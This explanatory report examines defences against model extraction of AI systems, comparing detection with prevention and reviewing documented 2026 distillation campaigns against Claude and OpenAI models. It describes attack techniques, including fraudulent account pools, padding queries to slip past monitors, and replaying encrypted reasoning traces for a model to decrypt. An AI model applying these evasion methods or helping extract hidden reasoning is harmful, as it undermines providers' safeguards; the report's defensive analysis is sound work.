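# Detection versus prevention in defending against model extraction

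## What is model extraction, and how do detection and prevention differ?

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is the copying of an AI model through its answers. Without obtaining the model's files, the attacker sends it questions and uses the replies either to work out the model's internal numbers or to train another model that can do the same things. RAND's *Model Extraction* rates such attacks as relatively easy against a service that has no access controls or query limits. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

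The organisation that runs a model (the provider) can respond to copying in two broad ways. Detection means trying to recognise the copying once it has begun and cutting the copier off. Prevention means arranging the service so that anyone who tries to copy the model gets less out of it, which does not require the provider to know who the attacker is.

### Accounts, queries and training data

Companies that build the most capable models often keep them on their own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its answer. The customer opens an account and gets a key, a long string of characters sent with each request, or query, so that the provider knows whom to bill. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2022) describes the usual commercial arrangement as pay-per-query.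 The provider keeps the model's parameters, the numbers set by training that determine every answer.

The answers do not. A list of questions with a strong model's answers beside them is good material for training a weaker model, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, write the whole process in two short expressions. If the attacker sends B queries q₁, …, q_B and trains on the responses r₁, …, r_B, then

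D = {(q₁, r₁), …, (q_B, r_B)} and f_S = Train(D).

D is the training set, f_S is the copy, and B is the query budget, which is limited by money and the provider's rate limits. The model that answers the queries is called the teacher, and the one that learns from its answers is called the student. In the simplest version of the training step, the attacker takes an openly available model, shows it each question, and adjusts its parameters to make the teacher's answer more probable. One set-up in the benchmark pairs a large hosted teacher of 70 billion parameters with a student of 8 billion, which is small enough for the attacker to run at home.

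A teacher can also help train a student without supplying answers for it to imitate. According to Anthropic, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a rubric so that the grades could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, and most of it is legitimate. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, the term once meant only teaching the student to match the teacher's full probability distribution over possible outputs, which commercial APIs do not expose. Today it mostly means generating synthetic training data with a stronger model. Laboratories do this constantly, including to make cheaper versions of their own large models. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) cites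 Elon Musk's courtroom testimony that AI companies generally distil one another's models, and quotes the director of the White House science office, who called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

Distillation becomes extraction when it is done without permission. Providers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to use answers to build competing models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) uses the term "illicit distillation" only for covert campaigns on an industrial scale. Detection is difficult in large part because the text of a question doesn't show whether the sender has permission. An engineer checking a design, a customer with a licence to generate training data and a rival laboratory can all ask for the same worked solution.

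### What an attacker may want

The most literal target of model extraction is the model's parameters, which can be recovered with school algebra if the model is very simple. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, computes y = σ(θ·x), where x is the input, θ is the list of parameters, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. Since σ has an inverse, an attacker who sees y exactly can rewrite each answer as a linear equation in the unknown θ, θ·x = σ⁻¹(y). With as many independent equations as parameters, the attacker can solve for θ. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of one to four queries per parameter for linear models.

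Large networks are harder to extract this way because the equations become hard to write down, let alone solve, and the attack needs too many queries. Oliynyk and colleagues note that ten queries per parameter may be feasible for a model with 1,000 parameters but prohibitive for one with millions. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters would take 700 billion queries, more than 4,000 times the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to the largest campaign it has measured.

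Copying a model's behaviour on one task takes far fewer resources. For example, an attacker could submit images to a company's medical image classifier, record the categories it returns, and train another classifier to reproduce them. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) calls this functionality-stealing and defines it as minimising the gap between the copy's predictions and the original's on the attacker's queries. The natural measure of success is fidelity, which is how closely the copy agrees with the original, including on its mistakes.

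Many of the older defences address this case, and some depend on its details. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and ModelGuard both alter the confidence scores that a classifier returns for each category. A chatbot that returns only text has no such scores, so good results for these methods do not automatically apply to it.

General skill is a different prize again. An attacker who wants a student that programs or reasons well has no need for it to sound like the teacher. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues shows how far the two aims can come apart. One attack, Model Leeching, keeps only the parsed answer from each response and throws the rest away. After 1,000 queries its student averaged 61.05% on six tests of ability, practically level with the best attack at 61.12%. Yet it scored only 0.073 on a measure of textual similarity to the teacher, where a student trained on the full responses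 scored 0.337. (Some of that accuracy was presumably in the student before training, so the figures separate the two aims without measuring how much skill moved across.)

Most of the campaigns that came to light in 2026 targeted general skills. Anthropic says they sought coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools. Distillers especially want reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out an answer, which providers often hide or summarise. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes the company calling these traces the most valuable kind of data for distillation. Anthropic's September account describes several laboratories obtaining full hidden traces, though Sokhansanj had written in July that there was no evidence of this.

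### From first query to release

A campaign begins when the attacker obtains accounts and sends a first query. The queries continue until the provider notices something suspicious, such as their volume, repetition, or a payment method that many accounts share. The provider investigates, confirms the extraction, and bans the accounts. The attacker then returns with new accounts, as Alibaba did when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and the traffic moved to a second pool. At some point the attacker trains the student model, and later releases it as a product or an open model.

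These events can overlap. The attacker can start training on the first batch of answers while still collecting more. A ban has no effect on answers the attacker has already saved.

Two quantities help in comparing defences. The exposure window is the time from an attacker's first malicious query until the provider stops answering that attacker. The amount taken is the number of useful answers the attacker collects in that time. As a rough formula,

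amount taken = r × T × u,

where r is the number of queries answered per day, T the exposure window in days, and u the share of answers that are useful for training. With 50,000 answers a day, ten days and a useful share of 80%, the attacker leaves with 400,000 useful answers. Detection works on T. Prevention works on r and u, from the first day and against an attacker whom nobody has identified. T belongs to the attacker and not to the account, so a ban that the attacker sidesteps with a second pool of accounts has not closed the window.

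Access gating sets rules, before the first query, on who may use the model, from where, how much and at what price. Anthropic, for example, does not sell Claude in China, and it has tightened checks on educational and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had favoured. A query cap lowers r even for an attacker who gets past the checks.

Output limiting applies to every query from every customer. The provider withholds, shortens or alters part of the answer so that a student model trained on it learns less. The oldest form is to return a classifier's chosen category without the confidence scores. A current form is to show a summary instead of Claude's full reasoning.

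Query-time blocking also happens at each query, but the provider assesses each request before answering and refuses only those that look like extraction. This does not fit neatly into either detection or prevention. The provider has to recognise likely extraction, as in detection, but the attacker gets no information from a refused request, and the provider does not need to know who sent it.

Detection in the ordinary sense needs many queries, because a single query seldom reveals an attack. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless by itself and becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. For the same reason, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test whole windows of traffic against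 past benign traffic instead of scoring single requests. Such a detector can raise the alarm only after the provider has received a full window of queries. If the provider answers queries as they arrive, the attacker already has those answers by then.

Watermarking is the last defence to take effect. The provider hides a statistical or behavioural mark in its outputs and later checks a suspect model for traces of it. This can only happen once a copy exists and the provider has some way to examine it.

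### Competing classifications

Researchers classify these defences in ways that do not match. Oliynyk and colleagues separate reactive methods, which detect an attack during or after it, from proactive ones, which try to disrupt it. Chen and colleagues distinguish passive from active defences. Liu and colleagues group defences by whether they act on the query, the response or the finished student model.

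PRADA, a detection method, tests whether the distances between one user's queries follow the statistical pattern expected of normal use. Proof of work, a prevention method that Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot adapted to model extraction, makes the user's computer solve a puzzle before it gets an answer, with harder puzzles for queries that reveal more about the training data.

| Defence | Oliynyk and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
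|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Reactive (detection) | Active | Query detection |
| Proof of work | Reactive (detection) | Active | Not included |
| Altered outputs | Proactive (prevention) | Active | Response modification |
| Watermark | Reactive (detection) | Passive | Response modification, with a check after training |

Dziedzic and colleagues reasonably call proof of work proactive, because it makes extraction require more computation while the attack is still under way. Oliynyk and colleagues group it with monitoring defenses because it works by measuring queries. Both descriptions are accurate, but they classify the defense by different properties, so a reader who sees "active" or "proactive" in a paper has to check which property the writer means.

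The labels are most misleading for watermarking. A watermark stops no query, and in the formula above it doesn't change r, T, or u. People sometimes loosely call it prevention because, like anti-distillation methods, it changes the response. Liu and colleagues group the two for that reason, but are clear that their goals differ. Zhao and colleagues put proof of ownership in its own category, apart from both detection and prevention. Chen and colleagues point out that the owner can check for the mark only after the violation, when the copier may already have profited, and that the check doesn't help if the copier keeps the student for private use. Fear of being caught might still deter some attackers, which would be a kind of prevention, but that depends on what the owner can prove and to whom.

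### True and false positives

Any defence that involves recognising extraction will make mistakes, and two rates describe them. The true-positive rate is the share of extraction that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate use that it flags.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 legitimate accounts and 20 that belong to extractors. Its detector flags 18 of the extractor accounts, a true-positive rate of 90%, and 100 of the legitimate ones, a false-positive rate of 1%. Only 18 of the 118 flagged accounts (about 15%) belong to extractors, so banning them all would remove more than five legitimate customers for every attacker. When extractors are this rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce many more false alarms than correct detections.

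A false-positive rate is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of requests, accounts or periods of traffic. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports a rate below 0.1% for the safety system that Anthropic described in October 2026, but gives no unit. The rate is most likely a share of requests, since the system includes a classifier that blocks extraction attempts. At exactly 0.1% of requests, a legitimate customer who sends 1,000 requests would have one wrongly refused on average, whereas at 0.1% of accounts, 999 in 1,000 customers would be unaffected.

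## How much has an attacker gained by the time of detection?

By the time a provider detects extraction, it has already answered the queries that revealed the attack. The damage depends on how many useful answers the attacker collected before losing access and how much a student model can learn from them.

### The exposure window as a sum

The exposure window T has two parts: the time the provider takes to notice the extraction, and the time it then takes to investigate and cut off access. With r (queries answered per day) and u (the useful share) as before, the amount taken is

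N = r × u × (T_detect + T_act).

The harm is g(N), the skill that a student gains from N useful answers.

Measuring security in time is an old idea. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, proposed it for computer networks, with the rule

P > D + R,

where P is how long a barrier holds an attacker up, D is the time until someone detects the attack, and R is the time until someone stops it. A safe that takes half an hour to cut open is good enough if the alarm and the police together need ten minutes. When the barrier is worthless, P is zero and the owner is exposed for the whole of D + R. Schwartau gives the example of a jeweller's window. The alarm goes off within a second and the police arrive two minutes later, so the thief has 121 seconds, and the owner needs to know how much a thief can carry off in that time.

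The rule applies to extraction if P is the time an attacker needs to collect enough answers. An attacker who gets r answers a day, a fraction u of them useful, needs N*/(r × u) days to collect N* useful answers. At 50,000 answers a day, with 80% of them useful, collecting 100,000 useful answers takes 2.5 days, and the provider has to detect and stop the attacker before then. A query cap that halves r extends the deadline to five days, so prevention gives the provider more time for detection.

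A partial extraction is still useful to an attacker, because one who is detected after collecting half of the planned answers can train on that half.

We can compare the defences using the earlier ten-day campaign, which yielded 400,000 useful answers. We assume the provider took eight of those days to detect it and two to stop it. If each defence halves the one term it acts on, the results are as follows.

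| Defence | Term halved | Amount taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 400,000 |
| Access gating, such as a query cap | r | 200,000 |
| Query-time blocking that refuses half of the attacker's requests | r | 200,000 |
| Output limiting | u | 200,000 |
| Faster detection | T_detect | 240,000 |
| Faster bans | T_act | 360,000 |
| Watermarking | None | 400,000 |

Faster detection limits the attacker less than a query cap here because the provider still needs two days to act. If a provider detects extraction within an hour but takes a week to ban anyone, even a perfect detector would hardly reduce the total number of queries the attacker makes.

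### Why early answers usually teach most

A student model learns more from its first thousand answers than from each later thousand, so halving the number of answers an attacker takes doesn't halve the harm. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, measured this for SmolLM2-360M, a very small student with 360 million parameters. Before training, it solved 3.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Training on 1,000 answered questions raised its score by 7.5 percentage points, 3,000 by 10.4, and 10,000 by 15.9.

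The first 1,000 answers were therefore worth 7.5 points. The next 2,000 added about 1.5 points per thousand, and the last 7,000 about 0.8 per thousand. A simple power law runs close to all three measurements:

g(N) ≈ 7.5 × (N / 1,000)^0.33.

Three points are too few to establish a law, but if the formula holds, halving the amount taken would lower the gain by only about a fifth. The provider would have to cut the amount taken by 88% to halve the gain.

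One likely reason for the shape is that the first examples teach a student how to set out an answer and use the most common methods, while later examples increasingly repeat the same material. Experiments with repeated questions fit this explanation. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) enlarged a training set from 31,600 to 100,000 examples by having the teacher attempt the same tasks again, and the student's scores levelled off. When some of the tasks were reworded as well, the scores kept rising, even though the underlying problems were the same.

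The number of queries is an imperfect measure of how much an attacker has gained. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, distinguish the query budget, the total number of calls to the teacher model, from the data budget, the number of different prompts the attacker has. An attacker with few good prompts can partly compensate by sending each one several times. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, found that they could get at least sixteen times as many training examples from the same questions this way and still improve the student model.

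The choice of questions can matter more than their number. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks, taking 10,000 examples from each. They tested the resulting student models on a 100-task version of SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in real software. The student trained on the best source for that test solved 32% of the tasks, and the one trained on the worst-ranked source solved none. An attacker who chooses well therefore has a high u from the first day.

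### What one student had learned by the first alarm

Khilar also used the gain curve to estimate how much the student would have learned from the queries sent before a monitor raised an alarm. The simulated attacker spread about 1,640 queries a week over 50 accounts, and the monitor looked each week for groups of accounts whose questions were jointly unusual.

The answer depends on how sure the provider wants to be. One rule raises the alarm in the first week that crosses a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, counted in weeks. False alarms add up under this rule: in later data that Khilar had kept aside for a final test, a quarter of the runs with no attacker in them produced an alarm within 16 weeks. The stricter rule gathers evidence over several weeks and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. For one of the monitor's tests, the results on the data that Khilar used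 during development were:

| What the attacker sent | Alarm rule | Typical first alarm | Gain held by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | First weekly alarm | Week 1 | 8.8 points |
| Mathematics only | Stricter rule | Week 3 | 12.7 points |
| Half mathematics, half ordinary prompts | First weekly alarm | Week 3 | 9.5 points |
| Half mathematics, half ordinary prompts | Stricter rule | Week 15 | 15.5 points |

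A weekly monitor can hardly raise an alarm sooner than the first week, but by then the attacker had 55% of what the student would have learned from 10,000 queries. By the time the stricter alarm went off, the attacker had 80%.

The padded campaigns show why u and T must be considered together. The ordinary prompts taught the student nothing about mathematics, so padding halved u. But it also delayed the stricter alarm from week 3 to week 15, and the attacker ended up with more skill than without padding. The 15.5 points must be an extrapolation, since Khilar's measurements stop at 10,000 queries and the campaign would have sent about 24,600 by then. In the held-out data, this test usually missed padded campaigns for the full 16 weeks. A modified test caught them in the first week, when the attacker had gained 5.6 points, so a better detector can remove the advantage of padding.

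These figures assume that the provider acts as soon as the alarm sounds. If it spends two weeks investigating an alarm from the first week, the attacker still reaches 12.7 points. Banning the flagged accounts may also miss most of the campaign. In the development data, nearly all the accounts that this test flagged belonged to the attacker, but they made up only 12% to 31% of the attacker's accounts.

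Khilar stresses that the study is small. It used one student, one benchmark and two training runs with different random seeds, and the answers came from existing datasets and chat logs instead of a live teacher. The test had 400 problems, so the gap between 8.8 and 12.7 points is about 16 problems. Even after the full 10,000 queries, the student solved only 19% of them, too few for a commercial mathematics model.

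The detection times are probably too favourable to the provider. The attacker's accounts made up 14% to 50% of those under observation, far more than they would on a large commercial service. The attacker also sent queries very slowly. A real campaign collecting 50,000 answers a day would pass 10,000 queries in under five hours, and a weekly monitor would be too slow to stop it before then.

### A student that already has the skill

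A second student in the same study, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned much faster. This model, with about 500 million parameters, gained 9.8 points on GSM8K from 100 mathematics questions, and 900 questions produced no larger gain. At Khilar's rate of 1,640 queries a week, an attacker would collect 100 answers in about ten hours, before any realistic alarm.

It is less clear how much the provider would have lost. Khilar's explanation is that this student could already do the mathematics and learned from the examples only how the answers should look. If so, most of the 9.8 points would not have been a loss to the provider, because the attacker could have gained them from almost any competent source of worked answers.

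How much detection can achieve depends on how close a real attacker is to each of these two students. A rival laboratory with a strong model of its own may need only a few examples to bring out abilities that its model already partly has. Detection is too slow to protect these abilities, and protecting them has little value. The abilities worth protecting are those the rival's model lacks, and the rival needs many more answers to acquire them, which gives the provider more time to detect the attack.

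### How many answers larger students need

The best evidence on larger students comes from open research projects, which mostly distil publicly available teachers but train their students much as an extractor would. Raoof and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, which is almost 90 times the size of Khilar's student, on 100,000 traces of a teacher doing coding and command-line tasks. Each trace records a whole task, including the commands the teacher ran. The student's score rose from 29.1% to 54.0% on the full SWE-bench Verified test and from 7.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

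Most of the improvement on Terminal-Bench came early. The first third of the data produced nearly three-quarters of the 18.7-point gain, and the last 68,400 traces added only 5.0 points. The gains came even earlier for a smaller student with 8 billion parameters. Its average over seven tests rose from 10.2% to 24.3% with 10,000 traces, but only to 27.4% with 100,000.

The first traces help an attacker even more if they continue with reinforcement learning. When Raoof and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the 8-billion-parameter model without any teacher traces, its average on three core tests rose only from 2.7% to 3.6%. A version first trained on 10,000 traces rose from 15.1% to 21.7%, and on the seven tests it scored slightly higher than the student trained on 100,000 traces alone. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues,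 2026) likewise found that copied answers give later reinforcement learning a better start, so a test taken straight after distillation can understate what the attacker gained.

Reasoning datasets can be even smaller. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two well-known sets, S1 with 1,000 examples and LIMO with 817. LIMO's examples average about 7,100 tokens (word fragments), but an attacker collecting 50,000 answers a day would have 817 in under half an hour. Their creators chose the questions very carefully, though, and a thousand answers to arbitrary questions would probably teach a student model much less. The students trained on these sets may also have already had much of the skill, like Khilar's second student.

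Early answers are not the most valuable for every skill. Guha and colleagues report scores for successive generations of a reasoning student with 7 billion parameters. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, the starting model scored 15.0%. The version trained on 17,000 examples scored 14.3%, the one trained on 114,000 scored 29.3%, and the one trained on a million scored 60.7%. An attacker banned after 17,000 answers would have gained nothing on this test. On a programming test, the 17,000-example student scored 27.4%, compared with 36.2% for the starting model. The quality of the data changed between generations along with its quantity, so size doesn't explain the whole rise.

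Interconnects makes a similar point about real campaigns. It argues that the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are too few to matter much to a leading laboratory's next model. It estimates that the two larger campaigns Anthropic reported, by Moonshot and MiniMax, yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model. By comparison, the open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for the equivalent stage of its training. Interconnects also warns that a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student worse, and that fitting them into an existing training process is a research problem.

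The large gains that Raoof and colleagues got from 100,000 traces only seem to conflict with this, because both the units and the student models differ. They kept only traces with at least five turns, so if each turn is one exchange with the teacher, 100,000 traces take at least half a million exchanges. Their student, Qwen3-32B, was weak at long computer tasks and had a lot to learn from a good teacher, whereas a leading laboratory's model starts out stronger and has less to learn.

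The evidence therefore doesn't support a single threshold for how many answers an attacker needs. A thousand well-chosen examples can bring out a skill the model already nearly has. Tens of thousands of traces can make a mid-sized model much better at coding tasks. Improving a model that is already close to the best probably takes millions of exchanges, though that estimate is one analyst's judgement, not an experimental result.

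### Why a ban recovers nothing

Banning an attacker doesn't delete the answers they have already saved, which are ordinary text files on their own disk. A provider can make a stolen access key useless by canceling it, but it can't do the same to saved answers.

The attacker can also pool answers from many accounts. Suppose a provider bans ten accounts after 1,000 answers each. On Khilar's curve, training on the answers from one account gains the attacker 7.5 points, but training on all 10,000 gains 15.9. The attacker can also pool answers from campaigns months apart, so N has to count everything the attacker has ever collected. If a provider measures its success by how quickly it bans each account, its results can improve every month while the attacker's collection keeps growing.

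The attacker can also reuse stored answers after training the first student, either to train a second, larger one or to start again from a better open model when one appears. Some of what an attacker takes has uses other than imitation. According to Anthropic, the laboratories it accused wanted Claude's responses either for direct training or to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. An attacker can use a good task with a checkable solution to train many generations of models without further access to the original model.

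### What a late alarm still saves

Late detection is still useful. A ban can't take back the answers an attacker already has, but it stops the attacker from collecting more, and later answers have value even when they add less than earlier ones. In the experiment by Raoof and colleagues, the last 68,400 traces added 7.7 points on the 100-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a gain that a laboratory competing for customers would want. When a skill improves slowly at first, as the AIME scores did, an early ban could prevent nearly all of the gain.

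Stored answers also go out of date, because they reflect only what the teacher could do when it gave them. An attacker who wants the next model's abilities has to query that model. MiniMax evidently wanted them, since it redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Interconnects expected Claude's advantage as a teacher of long computer tasks to shrink within months as other models caught up. If that is typical, an attacker who loses access falls behind again fairly soon, and the provider benefits from every month the attacker can't return.

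Some uses of a teacher need continuous access. In reinforcement learning, the student keeps producing new attempts, and a grader has to score each one. An attacker who uses the provider's model as the grader, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did, can't collect the grades in advance because the attempts don't exist yet. A ban during the run would stop it or force the attacker to find another grader. The attacker could train a substitute on the old grades, but it would probably be worse. Interconnects argues that the best models now depend on large amounts of reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts, which copied answers can't replace. A laboratory without the computing power for that stage can't compensate by collecting more answers.

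Detection can also reveal who is copying. Anthropic says it identified MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic traced the campaign through request metadata and technical infrastructure, and checked the timing against MiniMax's published product plans. A query cap slows an extractor but doesn't produce this kind of evidence. Anthropic also says it shares technical indicators of these campaigns with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Other providers that receive these indicators can look for the same attacker in their own traffic, which may shorten their T_detect by weeks.

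## How long did the documented campaigns run before they were stopped?

Only one public case has both a start date and a cut-off date. In that case, OpenAI shut down the campaign in July 2026, about four weeks after its earliest known activity. For the others, providers have published how many exchanges they counted, and often over which weeks, but not when they first noticed the extraction or when the attacker lost access.

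### OpenAI's four weeks in July

The operators wanted the reasoning traces that OpenAI hides from customers. OpenAI gives the customer's software an encrypted copy of each trace, which the software sends back with the next request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. The operators pasted these encrypted copies into new conversations and asked a model to decrypt them and write out the contents.

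OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity it observed to the first week of July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives the date as 1 July and reports low volume at first. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that matched an extraction pattern. OpenAI then found related prompts from more than 15,000 users, and by 28 July it had fully disrupted the group. It banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, tightened its sign-up controls, and closed a route for replaying another user's encrypted reasoning.

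The exposure window was therefore about 27 days. The split between T_detect and T_act is less clear, because OpenAI hasn't given the day of discovery. If the late spike drew OpenAI's attention and staff then found the earlier traffic in the logs, detection took a little over three weeks and action another three or four days. But Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI first spotted the activity on 1 July, which would mean it watched the campaign for almost the whole period. The first reading seems likelier, since The Tribune gives 1 July as the day the activity began.

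Even the start date is uncertain, because some of the first low-volume traffic may have come from independent researchers who were testing a closely related attack on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July.

During the spike, users sent an average of no more than four requests each, so a cap on individual accounts would hardly have affected them. The amount taken is unknown. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts succeeded, which models the operators targeted, or how many of the users had links to Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory it named.

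### Volumes without dates

By contrast, Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure gives large totals but almost no dates. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax, through a total of about 24,000 accounts. It described new detectors and stricter account checks, but didn't say when any of the three campaigns began, was discovered or was cut off.

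MiniMax's campaign has the most information about timing. Anthropic discovered it before MiniMax released the model it was training, and MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. But Anthropic didn't date either event or name either model, though one name would have helped to date the campaign.

Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released its model, but by the end MiniMax had collected 13 million exchanges, far more than most student models need. Some of those exchanges may have come after Anthropic noticed the campaign. Anthropic says the case let it follow an attack from data generation through to model launch, so it is unclear whether Anthropic allowed some access to continue in order to watch.

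Google reported a smaller campaign the same month. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes more than 100,000 prompts intended to reproduce the Gemini model's reasoning ability in languages other than English. The article doesn't give any dates, the number of accounts or the attacker's name.

### The campaigns of spring and summer 2026

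Anthropic published more campaign dates in September, when it accused seven Chinese laboratories of model extraction. It says it disrupted all the campaigns it described, and that it blocks requests and bans accounts once it is confident they are part of a campaign. The table lists these cases with the earlier ones and OpenAI's.

| Operator and target | Dates disclosed | Volume | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
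| DeepSeek, Claude | None (reported February 2026) | Over 150,000 exchanges | Part of about 24,000 |
| Moonshot, Claude | None (reported February 2026) | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax, Claude | None (reported February 2026) | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| Xiaomi, Claude | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba, Claude | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
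| Moonshot, Claude | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day relay |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), Claude | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day run |
| DeepSeek, Claude | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not disclosed |
| Moonshot-linked and other users, OpenAI | 1 to 28 July 2026 | 16,000 requests in the two-day spike; total not disclosed | Over 15,000 |

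The table has no discovery dates, and only OpenAI's row has a cut-off date. The periods beside Anthropic's counts may cover only the days it examined, rather than the full campaigns, but they still set a minimum. If Anthropic answered DeepSeek's queries across 14 days in July, the exposure window was at least that long.

Alibaba's campaign shows how incomplete a first discovery can be. On 10 June, Anthropic told two US senators in a letter that the campaign had made 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026). Three months later, Anthropic gave a count for May to July that was more than five times as large. It hasn't explained how the two figures relate, and the numbers of accounts don't obviously match. If Anthropic counted exchanges the same way both times,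 at least 122 million came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day compared with 640,000 a day before. Either Alibaba sped up greatly after Anthropic found the campaign, or the June count missed most of the traffic.

Some exchanges in the table did not produce a useful answer. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests to Claude from its own customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, and it saved at least some of the replies. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up traces it had already captured. The useful share u therefore differed between campaigns, and no provider has estimated it.

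Even a small test can show an attacker which techniques work. One laboratory sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for drawing out its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the laboratory based a larger attack on the few that worked.

All three companies that Anthropic named in February appear again in its September report. DeepSeek's count rose from 150,000 exchanges in the first report to 12.1 million in the second, about 80 times as many, and the second figure covers only two weeks of July. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but the February disclosure didn't end these companies' access. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that replacing banned accounts takes hours, and that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's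 API as early as 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI was still warning Congress about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts". If these allegations are right, DeepSeek has had access to one American provider or another, perhaps with interruptions, for at least a year and a half.

### How providers identified the attackers

Extractors open accounts under false names, so a provider has to work out which accounts belong together and then who controls them. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods, which linked them to one another but not to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers at the company through request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each query.

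Anthropic identified Moonshot in a similar way, by matching metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also checked its findings against the company's product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, and their reports are valuable because they don't depend on Anthropic's reading of its logs.

Shared accounts make attribution harder. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several laboratories bought access through the same resale networks. A provider that assigned all of an account's traffic to one company would overcount that company's requests. Alibaba's software added the same fixed prompt to every request, and a marker like that is more useful than the account itself for telling apart the users of a shared account.

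Attribution also takes time. Anthropic says it tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one, so that it can act against the whole operation. This may prevent the attacker from switching accounts, but T_act grows if the provider leaves the accounts open while it gathers evidence. Anthropic hasn't published how long attribution usually takes.

Outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson found no technical evidence for this in OpenAI's statement, and the company declined to add any "for security reasons". Anthropic describes the kinds of evidence it used but hasn't published the underlying logs. Both companies accuse Moonshot of replaying encrypted reasoning in new conversations in the same summer, which gives the attribution some support. But the technique alone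 can't identify Moonshot, because Anthropic says DeepSeek used it too.

### The American agencies' longer timeline

The NSA, CISA and FBI date the campaigns earlier than the companies do. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies date Moonshot's activity to mid-2025 at the latest, Alibaba's and MiniMax's to late 2025, and StepFun's to late 2025 and early 2026. They recommend measures including information-sharing and altered answers for suspected extractors.

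The dates for DeepSeek cannot all be right as written. The agencies allege that it used a list of American models to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month before the oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out. The list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September, all after the stated period ended. The list makes more sense if the agencies meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025, and if the period ran to the end of that year. Microsoft's sighting in 2024 supports the early start, but not the claim about which models DeepSeek used.

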